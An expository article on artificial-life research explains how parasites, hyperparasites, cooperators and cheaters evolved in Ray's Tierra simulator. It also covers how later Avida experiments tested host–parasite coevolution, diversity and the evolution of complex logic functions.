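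Ray's Tierra manual, *Tierra.doc 17-3-98 documentation for the Tierra Simulator* (1998), shows a parasite partway through reproduction. The parasite, an organism of type 0045aaa, starts at cell 12,595, but its instruction pointer is at cell 12,572, so it is running code 23 cells before its own beginning. Its registers indicate that seven of its 45 instructions are still to be copied. The return address stored in its processor is cell 12,628, which is 33 cells into its own code and holds its divide instruction.

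The flip is a fairly ordinary accident. The ancestor consists of 400 bits, and changing the right one produces the parasite. In a sample run recorded in the manual, copying errors flipped about one bit for every 630 instructions copied. At that rate, one birth in eight has a flip, and about one in 3,100 has the necessary flip. The run had about 3,600 births in its first four million steps, so copying errors alone could be expected to produce this mutant about once in that time. Soon afterwards, the log lists 14 adults of type 0045aaa.

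Over several days, Ray's software saved more than 29,000 genotypes, or distinct programs. Of these, 191 had exactly 45 instructions, while no other length below 74 had more than 17 genotypes. This peak makes sense if a misplaced end marker repeatedly produced programs of that length, although some of the 191 were probably variants of one another and did not originate separately.

### What the host loses

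The parasite runs the host's code with its own processor, so the host can keep reproducing at the same time. In Messenger's *Digital Darwinism* (1992), Ray compared the parasite to a person reading a newspaper over someone's shoulder. In his 1991 paper, Ray called such parasites "commensal", a biological term for organisms that benefit from another organism without harming it.

The host does lose by competition. Copying takes ten steps per instruction, so the parasite saves 350 steps by copying 45 instructions instead of the ancestor's 80. It should need about 463 steps for each offspring after the first, compared with the ancestor's 813. In *parasites*, Ray (1996) describes such organisms as replicating almost twice as fast as their hosts. A self-sufficient program that was equally short and fast would harm the hosts just as much.

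Unlike such a program, the parasite also suffers when hosts become rare. More of its calls fail because no copy procedure is within the search limit. Each failed call is an error that can move the parasite up the reaper's queue, so parasites die sooner. The hosts then recover, which gives the remaining parasites more code to use. This cycle still occurred when Ray turned off mutation so that the organisms bred true, which showed that it needs no further evolution.

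### What Ray designed

Ray told Messenger that he had "no idea" types like the parasite would appear. He had expected to spend years improving the machine and writing better programs for it, but he told Levy, "I never had to write another creature."

But several of Ray's decisions made this parasite possible. If Tierra had prevented organisms from running each other's code, the mutant's call would have failed and 0045aaa would never have been born. The search limit of 200 to 400 cells usually put at least one host within reach, because adults were about 160 cells apart on average. A limit of 20 would have left most parasites without a host. Ray also chose the templates 1100 and 1110, which differ by only one bit. If the ancestor's end template had differed from 1100 by two bits, no single flip could have turned one into the other. Ray wrote that he had designed no particular evolutionary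 potential into the ancestor, so the one-bit difference seems to have been luck.

Ray's settings for the slicer determined how much the parasite gained by being short. The communities whose ecology he studied in detail, which generally contained many parasites, all had settings that favoured small organisms. If each organism had instead received one step per turn for each of its instructions, the ancestor would have had 80 steps per turn and the parasite 45, and each would have needed just over ten turns to produce an offspring. The parasite would still have taken up less memory, but it would have reproduced no faster than its host.

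## Tierra: immunity, hyperparasites, cooperation and cheating

The parasite 0045aaa could reproduce only by running code in other organisms, and that code kept mutating. Some of the mutants were hosts that 0045aaa could not exploit. Ray's software named each type by its length and three letters for its order of discovery, so 0079aab was the second type it saved with 79 instructions.

### Resistance and a way round it

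To test whether 0079aab was resistant, Ray placed a single 0045aaa parasite between two 0079aab organisms in the soup. The parasites multiplied a little but soon died out, whereas 0045aaa and the ancestor had coexisted indefinitely. In soups that evolved freely, organisms of 79 instructions sometimes dominated for long periods, during which parasites kept appearing but failed to spread.

Ray (1993), in *Synthetic Life*, explained one form of resistance but did not say which organisms had it. The ancestor measures itself only once, then keeps its address and length in its registers. Copying advances the address and counts the length down to zero, so the ancestor's copy procedure saves the original numbers first and restores them afterwards. An immune host's procedure does not preserve them. A parasite that calls it still gets one offspring, but the parasite's registers hold useless numbers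 when its instruction pointer returns. If the procedure skipped the saving and restoring, for example, the parasite would next try to reserve zero cells for an offspring.

The host loses its own measurements too, so it has to measure itself again before each offspring. Measuring takes only about 26 of the 839 steps in the ancestor's first reproduction, and a host with 79 instructions saves ten steps because it has one fewer instruction to copy.

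A parasite can get round this defence by also measuring itself each time. Parasites of 51 instructions occasionally invaded soups dominated by organisms of 79, and Ray tested fifteen types of that length against 0079aab. Only 0051aao, the last of the fifteen to appear, could coexist with it, so length alone did not explain its success. 0051aao descended directly from 0045aaa, with seven new instructions replacing instruction 39. Instruction 39 comes just after the template for the jump that starts another offspring, so the change might have sent the pointer back to the measuring code, but Ray did not establish this.

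Ray thought that parasites caused rearrangements that a flipped bit cannot, such as the insertion of seven instructions. His reason was that parasites' calls can reach dead or half-copied code as easily as a living host's, so pieces of different organisms end up in one offspring. In complex communities, this mixing kept evolution going even without flipped bits or faulty instructions.

It is not obvious why resistance should spread in Tierra. A parasite does not slow down the host whose code it runs, and when resistance eliminates a parasite, any nearby organism can use the freed memory, resistant or not. Ray observed that immune hosts often increased once they appeared. He did not report putting resistant and susceptible hosts in the same soup, with and without parasites, which would have shown whether resistance was the reason.

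### How a hyperparasite captures a processor

A hyperparasite gains more directly. Ray's example, 0080gai, is the same length as the ancestor but differs from it in 19 instructions. Two of the resulting changes in behavior explain its success.

The ancestor's copy procedure ends by sending the pointer back to the address the caller stored, whereas 0080gai's ends with a jump to 0080gai's own divide instruction. The jump makes no difference when 0080gai runs the procedure itself, since its pointer would have gone there anyway, but a parasite's pointer no longer returns to the parasite's own code. 0080gai also returns to its beginning after dividing and measures itself again, while the ancestor goes straight on to reserve memory for another offspring.

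The flow chart in Ray's 1991 paper makes it possible to follow a parasite's processor through this code.

1. The parasite calls the nearest copy procedure, which belongs to a hyperparasite, and the procedure copies the parasite as usual.
2. The pointer jumps to the hyperparasite's divide instruction, which gives the parasite's offspring a processor of its own.
3. The pointer moves to the beginning of the hyperparasite and runs the measuring code, which replaces the numbers in the registers with the hyperparasite's address and its length, 80.
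4. The parasite's processor reserves 80 cells and copies the hyperparasite into them. It goes on making hyperparasites until the reaper removes the parasite.

A parasite with only hyperparasites within reach therefore leaves at most one offspring of its own kind. Such parasites cannot increase in number, and their numbers fall whenever one dies before reproducing. The hyperparasites gain the parasites' processors. Ray (1996) describes a hyperparasite producing two offspring at once, one with its own processor and one with the parasite's. Each captured processor is a considerable gain, because an organism in Tierra can normally reserve memory for only one offspring at a time.

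*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, calls what Tierra's parasites do "informational" parasitism and what hyperparasites do "energy" parasitism. The distinction matters for selection because a hyperparasite gains extra offspring by exploiting parasites, while an immune host benefits only from having fewer competitors.

Hyperparasites and immune hosts both measure themselves before producing each offspring, so an immune host might have become a hyperparasite by changing only where its copy procedure sent the instruction pointer. Ray described hyperparasitism as a response that went beyond immunity, but he did not publish the ancestry of the hyperparasite 0080gai, so it is unclear whether 0080gai evolved this way.

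### Cooperation and cheating

After hyperparasites drove the parasites extinct, the soup contained mostly close relatives. Some of the hyperparasites' descendants could reproduce only beside others of their kind, and Ray called these social hyperparasites.

His example, 0061acg, has 61 instructions. It also jumps back to measure itself, but the template it searches for is at the end of its code instead of the beginning. The search runs backwards, so it finds the matching template at the end of the organism just before 0061acg in memory. The instruction pointer lands there, runs off the end of that neighbour and enters the first instruction of 0061acg, where the measuring code begins. This works only if the neighbour is a similar organism.

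Ray thought this arrangement evolved because it allowed shorter programs. The ancestor has twelve templates of four instructions each. Social hyperparasites cut their templates to three instructions, which saves one instruction per template but reduces the number of possible patterns from sixteen to eight. With so few patterns, it helped that one template could serve two purposes and that a jump could land in a neighbouring program.

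Ray also linked cooperation to the close relationship between the organisms. In biology, relatedness can explain why an animal helps another even when this reduces its own chances of reproducing, because relatives tend to share the genes responsible. In Tierra, helping doesn't seem to harm the helper, whose processor keeps running while another organism's pointer passes through the last few cells of its code. A uniform population may matter simply because whichever organism lies in front will probably have the right template. Ray reported no experiment that could separate the two explanations.

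The cheater 0027aab has only 27 instructions. When it lies between two social hyperparasites, a pointer that runs off the end of the first enters the cheater before reaching the second. The cheater's code puts its own address and length into the registers, then sends the pointer into the second organism, skipping the measuring code that would have replaced those numbers. The social organism's processor then copies the cheater.

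The cheater exploits hyperparasites much as they exploit parasites, by changing the numbers that determine what a processor copies. The social organisms had become vulnerable because their pointers left their own code. Ray wrote that cheaters eventually invaded these communities, but he gave no figures for how common they became or what happened to the cooperators afterwards.

### Parasites and diversity with mutation switched off

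Ray turned mutation off for all his ecological tests. When parasites were present, he also required organisms to breed true, because their code would otherwise have kept mixing.

Ray compared the rise and fall of 0045aaa and its hosts to the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard model of predators and prey. In these equations, the number of prey, *H*, changes at a rate of *aH − bHP*, and the number of predators, *P*, changes at a rate of *cHP − dP*, where *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are constants. Prey reproduce and predators die at constant rates per individual, while encounters between them kill prey and allow predators to reproduce. The comparison is loose, because 0045aaa does not kill its hosts. Ray did not report fitting the equations to his counts.

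In another set of tests, he put an organism of 79 instructions in a soup with a longer one. Neither was a parasite.

| Length of the other organism | Result |
|---|---|
| 80 or 81 | Both survived in a small, stable cycle |
| 82 | A stable cycle for about 4 million instructions, then irregular swings that favoured neither |
| 89 | Died out in under 1 million instructions; it needed about 40% more steps than normal to reproduce |
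| 90 | Irregular swings that favoured the shorter organism |
| 93 | Died out after about 6 million instructions |

Small differences in length thus did not quickly eliminate either organism, and an inefficient program lost faster than one that was merely longer.

In the best-known of these tests, Ray examined whether a parasite affects how many kinds of host survive. He started a soup with hosts of 20 different lengths, and after 30 million instructions only the eight shortest remained. He then repeated the run with the same hosts plus the parasite 0045aaa. This time 15 host lengths survived along with the parasite. Ray compared the parasite to a keystone species, one whose presence allows many others to persist.

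The second run lasted about 35 million instructions according to the 1991 paper and 30 million according to a later version. Extra time would have given more hosts a chance to die out, so it cannot explain why more survived. A bigger problem is that Ray measured time by the total number of instructions that all organisms ran. Parasites used some of those instructions, which left the hosts fewer in which to outcompete each other, so part of the effect may have been a delay in extinction. Matching the two soups by the number of host generations would have been a fairer comparison. Ray also reported only one run of each kind.

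A common explanation for such effects is that enemies do most damage to whichever species is most common, which protects the rare ones. This may not apply to 0045aaa, which harms its hosts only by competition. The dissertation *Increase and Maintenance of Community Diversity by Positive Frequency-dependent Predation* tested the idea in Tierra with hand-designed predators that survived on processor time taken from prey. With mutation off, several competing kinds of prey survived together when predators attacked the common kinds disproportionately, but not when they attacked each kind in proportion to its numbers. With mutation on, communities under persistent, intensive predation were significantly more diverse than those without it, and prey evolved new templates that predators then evolved to match. These experiments support the idea that enemies can preserve diversity, but they do not show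 how Ray's parasite did so. Zaman, Devangam and Ofria later studied the question with evolving parasites in Avida, in *Rapid Host-Parasite Coevolution Drives the Production and Maintenance of Diversity*.

### How far the evidence goes

Ray's account is strongest where it explains how the organisms work. A program's code largely determines what it does on a virtual machine, so tracing the instruction pointer through 0080gai's code provides good evidence that it can capture a parasite's processor. Ray also studied resistance, and the parasite that overcame it, by running named organisms together and observing the result.

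The evidence for how often each of these types evolves is much weaker. Ray chose one example of each and published no count of the runs in which each appeared. In *Synthetic Life* he wrote that immunity evolved in "some runs" and that hosts "sometimes" became hyperparasites. He gave no timeline for the sequence from parasites to cheaters, which took about a billion instructions. His published list of saved genotypes has none with 27 instructions, so at least the cheater seems to have come from a different run.

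In *Replaying the Tape*, Taylor and Hallam criticised this habit in studies of systems like Tierra, which often described results as typical of many runs but rarely gave details. They ran their own system, Cosmos, 19 times, changing only the seed of the random number generator. For each measure, such as program length or the time needed to reproduce, they compared the runs at ten equally spaced times. Some runs differed significantly in their values, but none differed significantly in how much the values changed from one sample to the next. The runs had reached different outcomes by accumulating small differences of the same general kind. Taylor and Hallam recommended at least nine runs with different seeds to see a variety of results. However, Cosmos programs could not read each other's code, so these runs had no parasites like Tierra's and cannot show how reliably hyperparasites follow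 such parasites.

There is better evidence that parasitism itself does not depend on one particular set-up. In *Environmental bias forces parasitism in Tierra*, Hickinbotham and Stepney (2015) identified four sources of bias in how the system evolves. They ran simulations with the original configuration and with three of the biases removed. Without these three, parasitism still appeared and programs still tended to become more efficient. This result does not extend to later steps such as cooperation and cheating.

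Ray's ecological results may also not extend beyond soups that favoured small organisms. He created one further relationship by hand, splitting the ancestor into two partners that could reproduce together but not alone. One, with 46 instructions, could reserve memory and divide but had no copy procedure, much like 0045aaa. The other, with 64, had a copy procedure but lacked the loop that reserves memory and divides. This showed that Tierra allows organisms to depend on each other for mutual benefit, but Ray did not know whether such pairs had ever evolved there.

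### Long runs and dead communities

Ray's longest runs in 1991 lasted up to 2.86 billion instructions and used time slices that favoured neither small nor large organisms. He also raised the search limit to 10,000 cells so that large programs could evolve if size brought an advantage. Organisms with lengths in the 80s dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions. Programs about 400 to 800 instructions long then took over within one or two million instructions.

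These larger organisms went through long stable periods, when one or two lengths dominated, and shorter periods of rapid change. At the most chaotic times, many types could reproduce but none produced offspring of its own length. Ray compared the pattern to punctuated equilibrium, the theory that species change little for long periods and then change in short bursts.

Two of these communities died out soon after the dominant organisms had grown from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. In one, the last organisms able to reproduce had sterile offspring. Ray suspected that the programs had become too long for the mutation rate, which he had not lowered as they grew. This is plausible, since at his usual settings an offspring of the ancestor had only a 3% to 8% chance, roughly, of a copying error. An offspring with 1,000 instructions would have averaged 0.4 to 1 copying errors,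 plus errors from other sources. A third community died abruptly when Ray raised the mutation rate.

When Ray set the time slices to favour large organisms, lengths usually rose to the upper hundreds and then levelled off, though in one run they passed 23,000. Longer runs also produced more kinds of organism. A run of 526 million instructions produced 93 lengths with populations that reached at least five, and one of 2.56 billion produced 367. But a program can differ in length from its parent without doing anything new, so these counts are poor evidence of continuing innovation.

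### Why novelty ran out

Ray had defined life as self-replication combined with open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new forms. He first thought that Tierra's organisms met this definition, but later concluded, in *Evolution of Complexity*, that Tierra "inevitably enters a period of permanent evolutionary stasis". Taylor (2014), in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, writes that each run ended in a state where new variants still appeared but made no difference to reproductive success. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* reports that tests of several similar systems, and one of Tierra itself in 2000, also found no open-ended evolution. It points out that Tierra's organisms therefore fail Ray's own definition of life.

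Ray (1995) reported that parasites generally died out by the middle of a run at higher mutation rates but persisted at a lower rate. Programs shrank faster at high mutation rates, and relationships such as parasitism tended to disappear once programs were very short. One likely reason is that a parasite gains by leaving out code. The parasite 0045aaa could omit 35 of the ancestor's 80 instructions, but a parasite of a 22-instruction host could omit far fewer. Shorter programs may also have no separate copy procedure for a parasite to call.

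This helps explain why rivalry between organisms did not drive evolution indefinitely. Each new type changed what counted as an advantage for the others, as Ray had hoped when he chose not to impose selection. But implicit selection also favored short, fast programs, and over time that pressure could remove the code the rivalry depended on.

Taylor's broader explanation is that Tierra's language let organisms do little to each other besides finding and running each other's code, which the parasites, hyperparasites and cheaters all relied on. Organisms could not evolve new ways of sensing or changing their surroundings, and the soup had no resources for them to transform or exchange. They also could not change the virtual processor that interpreted their code.

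Measurements of individual programs also suggest that complexity did not grow steadily. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* estimates the complexity of 26 Tierran organisms, including the ancestor. On one of its two measures, the ancestor scored about 70 and none of the others scored higher. The nine that appeared latest all scored below 44, including one with 397 instructions. Organisms outside these 26 may have been more complex, but the measurements show that a longer program is not necessarily more complex.

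One exception was an organism that Ray examined after a run of fifteen billion instructions. It copied three instructions on each pass through its loop instead of one, which saved time on checks and jumps. It was only 36 instructions long but reserved 72 cells for each offspring. Nobody had designed this trick, and it doubled the organism's share of processor time only because Ray had made each organism's share in that soup proportional to the memory it held.

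### Network Tierra

Ray responded to stasis with Network Tierra, which he developed at ATR, a research institute near Kyoto. It ran on a network of computers and paused on any machine whose user was active, so processor time varied between machines and from moment to moment. Organisms could collect data about conditions on different machines and move between them. Ray hoped that a larger and more varied environment would create more opportunities for evolution, but he did not think that size alone would prevent stasis.

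Ray modelled Network Tierra on the evolution of animals and plants from single cells. A digital organism could have several instruction pointers running different parts of its code, and Ray treated each pointer as a cell. Cells were of the same type if they ran the same instructions. In earlier experiments, organisms that began with two pointers doing the same job had evolved more pointers, up to the maximum allowed. Ray wanted Network Tierra to produce cells that did different jobs.

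Ray started the experiment with an organism that had ten cells of two types. Two reproductive cells each copied half of the program. Eight sensory cells each gathered data from a different machine, then together determined which machine offered the best conditions for an offspring. The experiment tested whether evolution would produce a third cell type.

In the organisms that Ray's team analysed, the work of the sensory cells had split into at least two tasks, done by separate groups of cells. Identifying this split took much interpretation, because two pointers can run different instructions without doing usefully different things, and software could only partly automate the analysis. Ray called the split a first indication that the system could produce the kind of complexity increase he wanted. But he had started with two cell types and written the sensory code himself, so evolution had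 subdivided an existing job rather than creating a new one from nothing.

He wrote that no evolving digital organism had ever contained more than several thousand bits of genetic information, and that there was no evidence yet on whether evolution in computers could come anywhere near what it had achieved in living things.

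## Avida: controlled experiments with hosts and parasites

In 1992 Chris Adami, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, tried to get Tierra's organisms to do arithmetic. He supplied them with numbers and gave extra processor time to any organism that output the sum of two of those numbers. A few simple abilities evolved, but Ofria and Wilke write in *Avida* that Tierra limited what he could study. In the summer of 1993 Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown joined him in writing a new system, Avida, which gave researchers more control over the settings and recorded far more of what happened.

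Experimenters wrote Avida's first parasite, whereas Tierra's parasites arose on their own. They also wrote the rule for infection, which lets a parasite enter a host only if the two perform at least one calculation in common. In the main study, the parasite then takes 80% of the host's processor time. Hosts and parasites evolved under this rule by gaining and losing calculations. Because the first parasite was supplied, these experiments cannot show how parasitism begins, but they show how parasites affect the evolution of their hosts much better than Ray's do, since researchers could run many populations with parasites and many without.

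### Private memory and rewards for calculation

Tierra's organisms can run code anywhere in the soup. In Avida, each organism has its own memory, which by default no other organism can read, change or run. A parasite such as 0045aaa could not reproduce there because it could not reach a neighbour's copy procedure.

The first version of Avida also placed organisms on a grid, where a newborn replaced the oldest organism in its immediate neighbourhood. A successful type could therefore spread only from cell to cell. In Tierra a single reaper queue covers the whole soup, so a fast new organism can displace others anywhere. In *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"*, Adami and Brown thought this made Tierra's populations too uniform and liable to get stuck. They compared how long genotypes lasted in 40 runs of Tierra and 20 of Avida. Old genotypes were relatively more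 common in Avida, which they took as a sign of greater diversity. Later versions made the grid optional, and researchers studying parasites often let offspring land anywhere.

Avida rewards organisms for doing calculations, as Adami had tried to do in Tierra. Organisms take in strings of 32 binary digits, and an organism that outputs the correct answer to a calculation on the experimenters' list gets a faster processor. Adami and Brown wrote that the task organisms learn is "entirely at the control of the experimenter".

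The usual list has nine logic functions, which work on the digits one position at a time. Given 1100 and 1010, for example, NAND produces 0111, because it gives 0 only where both inputs are 1. EQU, short for "equals", produces 1001, with a 1 wherever the inputs match. NAND is the only one of the nine that Avida provides as an instruction, so organisms have to build the others from it. Researchers measure a function's complexity by the smallest number of NANDs it needs.

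| Function | The result is 1 where | NANDs needed | Speed multiplied by (2003 experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | the single input is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | the inputs are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | both inputs are 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | the first is 1 or the second is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | at least one input is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | the first is 1 and the second is 0 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | both inputs are 0 | 4 | 16 |
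| XOR | the inputs differ | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | the inputs are the same | 5 | 32 |

### How EQU evolved without parasites

Darwin thought that complex organs such as the eye had evolved through many intermediate stages, some of which served other purposes. In 2003, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested this idea in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, using the rewards in the table. The rewards multiplied together, so an organism that performed all nine functions would run about 33 million times as fast as one of the same length that performed none.

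Each population started with 3,600 copies of an organism that could reproduce but could not perform any of the functions. EQU required many instructions, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19. They ran each population for 100,000 updates. During one update, organisms execute an average of 30 instructions each. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When only EQU earned a reward, it evolved in none of 50, although those populations produced more genotypes, about 21.5 million each compared with 12.2 million.

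EQU thus depended on simpler functions, but not on any particular one. The researchers withdrew the reward for each of the eight simpler functions in turn, then for each pair. EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations, and at least once under each of the 36 reward schemes.

In one population that Lenski and colleagues traced mutation by mutation, the last mutation before EQU appeared destroyed the ability to perform NAND and cut the organism's expected rate of reproduction by more than half. When they reversed that mutation in the first organism to perform EQU, it could no longer perform EQU, so the new function depended on a mutation that was harmful when it arose.

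Lenski and colleagues expected readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding the simpler functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps. That is a good defence of Darwin's argument, but the steps in this experiment were useful only because the experimenters rewarded them. In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that completed EQU would have been harmful without the reward for EQU, because it damaged something else. Later work tested whether parasites could make complex functions advantageous to their hosts when the experimenters offered no extra reward for them.

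### How experimenters built a parasite

The International Society for Artificial Life credits Luis Zaman with introducing parasites into Avida. He and his colleagues at Michigan State University modelled them on lambda, a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. The bacterium takes in food through receptors on its surface, and lambda attaches to these receptors to get in. *E. coli* can become resistant by changing its receptors, and lambda can respond by changing the part that attaches to them. In Avida, logic functions stand in for receptors. A host has to perform at least one to obtain the resource it needs to reproduce, but any function it performs can let a parasite in.

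An infection goes as follows.

1. The parasite, which has its own code and instruction pointer, copies itself using processor time taken from its host.
2. It runs an instruction called inject, and the simulator sends the offspring to a randomly chosen cell.
3. The offspring infects the organism there if that organism has no parasite already and performs at least one of the same functions. Otherwise the infection fails.
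4. A successful offspring starts taking its share of the new host's processor time.

Experimenters can set the share of a host's processor time that a parasite takes. Zaman and colleagues (2011) found that parasites taking all of it killed the host, as a predator would, and that the numbers of hosts and parasites then rose and fell in the cycles the Lotka–Volterra equations describe. When parasites took half, the numbers stabilized. The usual setting of 80% leaves a host with a fifth of its time, so it takes about five times as long to reproduce. In *Environmental change makes robust ecological networks fragile*, Strona and Lafferty (2016) let the share mutate, starting from 100%.

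The designers also prevented a second parasite from entering an infected host. They gave hosts no instructions for creating extra instruction pointers, because that would have been an easy way to become resistant. When a host divided, the simulator cleared its infection, so parasites could not pass from parent to offspring. Without this rule, parasites would have benefited when their hosts reproduced well.

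The 2011 study used these parasites to test whether parasites preserve diversity among their hosts, a question Ray's keystone experiment had left open. It compared 50 populations with parasites and 50 without, excluding those in which the parasites died out. It measured diversity with the Shannon index, which is higher when there are more types and they are more equally common. Parasites raised the index by 1.78 on average, roughly the difference between having one common type and six. When the researchers stopped all mutation halfway through, as Ray had done in his ecological tests, the communities with parasites still ended with an index 1.15 higher than those without.

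The usual explanation, that enemies do the most damage to the most common type, also fits Avida better than Tierra, because Avida's parasites harm their hosts directly. Rare types therefore have an advantage, which biologists call negative frequency-dependent selection. The BEACON Center, a research centre at Michigan State, compares it to drivers avoiding a congested highway, who spread over many detours if the least-used one is always the fastest.

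### Fifty populations with parasites and fifty without

Zaman, Meyer and colleagues then tested whether parasites could make hosts more complex in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014). They replaced the rising scale of rewards with the same single resource for any of the nine functions, so EQU was worth no more than NOT, though it probably took longer to carry out.

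Every population started with one host that could perform only NOT, and could grow to 14,400 hosts. After 2,000 updates, the researchers added 400 parasites that could also perform only NOT to half of the populations. Each run had a different random seed and lasted 500,000 updates, or nearly 8,000 generations at the first host's rate of reproduction. For each population, the researchers counted the NAND operations in the most complex function each host performed and averaged the counts over all hosts.

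EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without. The researchers did not exclude the 12 populations whose parasites later died out, so the 17 may include some of them. In nearly all of those 12, the parasites died out only after hosts had evolved XOR or EQU.

These numbers are not directly comparable with the 23 of 50 in 2003, when runs were shorter, populations were smaller and the organisms started with no functions. Nothing in the treatment without parasites made EQU useful, which helps explain the zero there. Still, the difference between the two treatments is strong evidence that parasites made complex functions useful, as the experimenters' rewards had done earlier.

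Average complexity rose a little even without parasites. Zaman and colleagues explain this with the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's analogy of a drunkard leaving a pub. The drunkard staggers at random but cannot go back through the wall, so he eventually ends up in the street. Hosts started with the simplest function that would keep them alive. Mutants that lost it could not reproduce, while some that gained a harder one could, so the average could only drift upwards. The populations without parasites show the effect of this drift alone, which was much smaller than the rise in complexity with parasites.

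### Why the hosts became more complex

A host that performs NOT can escape its parasites by replacing NOT with another function. Seven of the eight other functions are more complex than NOT, which seems to explain the rise in complexity, but the first new function to evolve was nearly always NAND, the only one that is no more complex. The first new function required 1.10 NAND operations on average and never more than 2.

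Zaman and colleagues reject a simple arms race as a sufficient explanation for why hosts and parasites evolved harder functions, though they allow that escalation can occur alongside frequency-dependent selection. In the arms race that may have made cheetahs and gazelles faster, greater speed helps a gazelle against every slower cheetah. A harder function in Avida gives no such general protection. A host that performs only EQU is safe from a parasite that performs only NOT, but it would be equally safe if the two functions were swapped. Hosts and parasites could therefore switch back and forth between NOT and NAND forever.

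They propose instead that parasites keep the functions that let them infect earlier hosts. A host needs only one function, and each extra one exposes it to more parasites, so most hosts performed just one. Parasites benefit from having several because different kinds of host coexist, and they commonly evolved to perform four or five. If hosts moved from NOT to NAND and many parasites could perform both, going back to NOT would not help. Hosts escaped by evolving a function that few parasites could yet perform. This was usually a harder one, since simple functions evolve most easily and parasites tended to have them already.

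Zaman and colleagues call this a "memory" of past hosts. The information is in the genomes of the parasite population; no individual parasite records anything. Parasites can lose this information by mutation if the function stops being useful. The researchers tested the idea by calculating, for each of the nine functions, the proportion of parasites that could not infect a host performing only that function. As the runs went on, the functions that protected hosts from the most parasites were increasingly the complex ones.

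Another set of runs started with hosts and parasites that could perform only EQU, the hardest function, so hosts could not escape by evolving a harder one. When parasites were present, complexity first fell quickly because hosts escaped by evolving simpler functions. It then levelled off at an average of about 3 or more, which was higher than without parasites and apparently the same as in the runs that had started with NOT. The final difference between runs with and without parasites was therefore not a result of starting with simple organisms. These runs also show that parasites push hosts towards functions the current parasites cannot perform, even when those functions are simpler.

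### Removing, freezing and replaying the parasites

Four more treatments tested which features of the parasites mattered. In the first, the researchers removed all parasites halfway through runs otherwise identical to the originals. These "cured" hosts finished much less complex than hosts that kept their parasites, but more complex than hosts that had never had any. An early burst of coevolution therefore cannot explain the whole effect, which needed parasites to maintain it, although some of the added complexity lasted another 250,000 updates after the parasites were removed.

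The challenge treatment imitated a method from microbiology. The researchers generated thousands of mutants of a host and randomly picked one that resisted the current parasite. They then looked for a mutant parasite that could infect that host, followed by a host that resisted the new parasite, and so on for 50 rounds. Of 100 attempts, 56 completed all the rounds. The hosts ended up no more complex than those that had evolved without parasites.

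This shows that alternating defence and counter-defence is not enough to produce complexity. It supports the memory explanation, since a parasite facing one host at a time gains little by keeping old functions. But the treatment also removed all diversity and competition among hosts and among parasites, so it does not isolate the effect of memory. A more direct test would have let whole populations evolve while preventing parasites from performing more than one function.

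The other two treatments kept the diversity of the parasites but prevented them from responding to the hosts. In the frozen treatment, the researchers listed the parasite genotypes present halfway through an original run and gave each newborn parasite one drawn at random from that list. New hosts, starting again with NOT, became more complex than hosts without parasites but less complex than hosts whose parasites could evolve. Parasite diversity alone therefore produced some of the effect but not all of it.

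In the replay treatment, the researchers changed the set of parasites every 1,000 updates to match the history of an original run. Hosts met changing parasites, but the changes were responses to different hosts in the earlier run. These hosts also ended up between the two main treatments. Their advantage over hosts without parasites was less certain here, with about a 3% probability that chance alone would produce a difference that large.

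Zaman and colleagues conclude that the parasites had to respond to the particular hosts they encountered. The frozen treatment supports this well. The replay result is harder to interpret, because hosts drove the parasites extinct in 30 of the replay runs, compared with 12 of the original runs. Part of the shortfall may have occurred because hosts had no parasites left for much of the time. That problem hardly affects the frozen treatment, in which only 3 of 49 populations lost their parasites.

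### Hosts that could switch functions in one step

A host that has to change functions can gain the new one first and then lose the old one. In between, it performs both and is vulnerable to more parasites. A single mutation that swaps one function for the other avoids this intermediate stage. Zaman and colleagues tested how often such mutations were possible by taking the most common host from the end of each run and trying every possible change to a single instruction.

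Mutations that switched functions were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. This tendency to switch is a form of evolvability, the capacity to produce useful variation. Selection acts on existing hosts, so it cannot favour a genome for what its descendants might need. But lineages that happened to switch easily would have survived more often, making their genomes common. The researchers compare these genomes to the contingency loci of some disease-causing bacteria, which are stretches of DNA that mutate unusually often.

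Complex functions might be easier to switch, so the researchers also compared hosts from the two treatments that performed exactly the same functions. Hosts from populations with parasites still had more switching mutations, although the proportions tended to be lower in both groups. The test statistic implies more than 470 such pairs, all from the same 100 populations, so the pairs were not independent and the result is less certain than its p-value suggests. Hosts with a long history of changing functions may also have carried remnants of old code that a single mutation could restore. In that case, easy switching would be partly a by-product of their history rather than a trait that selection favoured.

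The hosts' family trees also differed. Avida records every birth, so the researchers could find the most recent common ancestor of all the hosts alive at the end. This ancestor typically lived 70% of the way through runs without parasites, which means that one lineage had replaced all the others fairly late, but only 3% of the way through runs with parasites. In the runs with parasites, several host lineages had coexisted for almost the whole experiment, as one would expect if being rare was an advantage.

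### Releasing parasites from the past

In *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities*, Strona, Bradshaw and colleagues (2023) used Avida to study what an old parasite would do in a later community. Their motivation was the release of microbes from melting ice and permafrost. Later hosts might have kept their resistance to an ancient parasite, or they might have lost it once the parasite was gone.

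The researchers created 100 virtual worlds with different sizes and resources and ran each 11 times for 250,000 updates. From each run they saved one parasite genotype that was alive at some point between updates 50,000 and 150,000, favoring common ones. Then they repeated the run with the same random seed, which reproduced its history exactly. At a point between updates 150,000 and 200,000, after the saved parasite's descendants had died out, they put copies of it into 5% of the world's cells. The original run served as the control. After they excluded runs that had lost their parasites before the release, 748 pairs remained.

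Only 3.1% of invaders had descendants 50,000 updates after arriving, compared with 5.4% of resident lineages, so coming from the past was no advantage on average. An invader's lineage outlasted, on average, about a third of the resident parasites that had been at least as numerous when it arrived. The invaders whose lineages lasted 50,000 updates often took over, with their descendants making up an average of 53% of the parasites.

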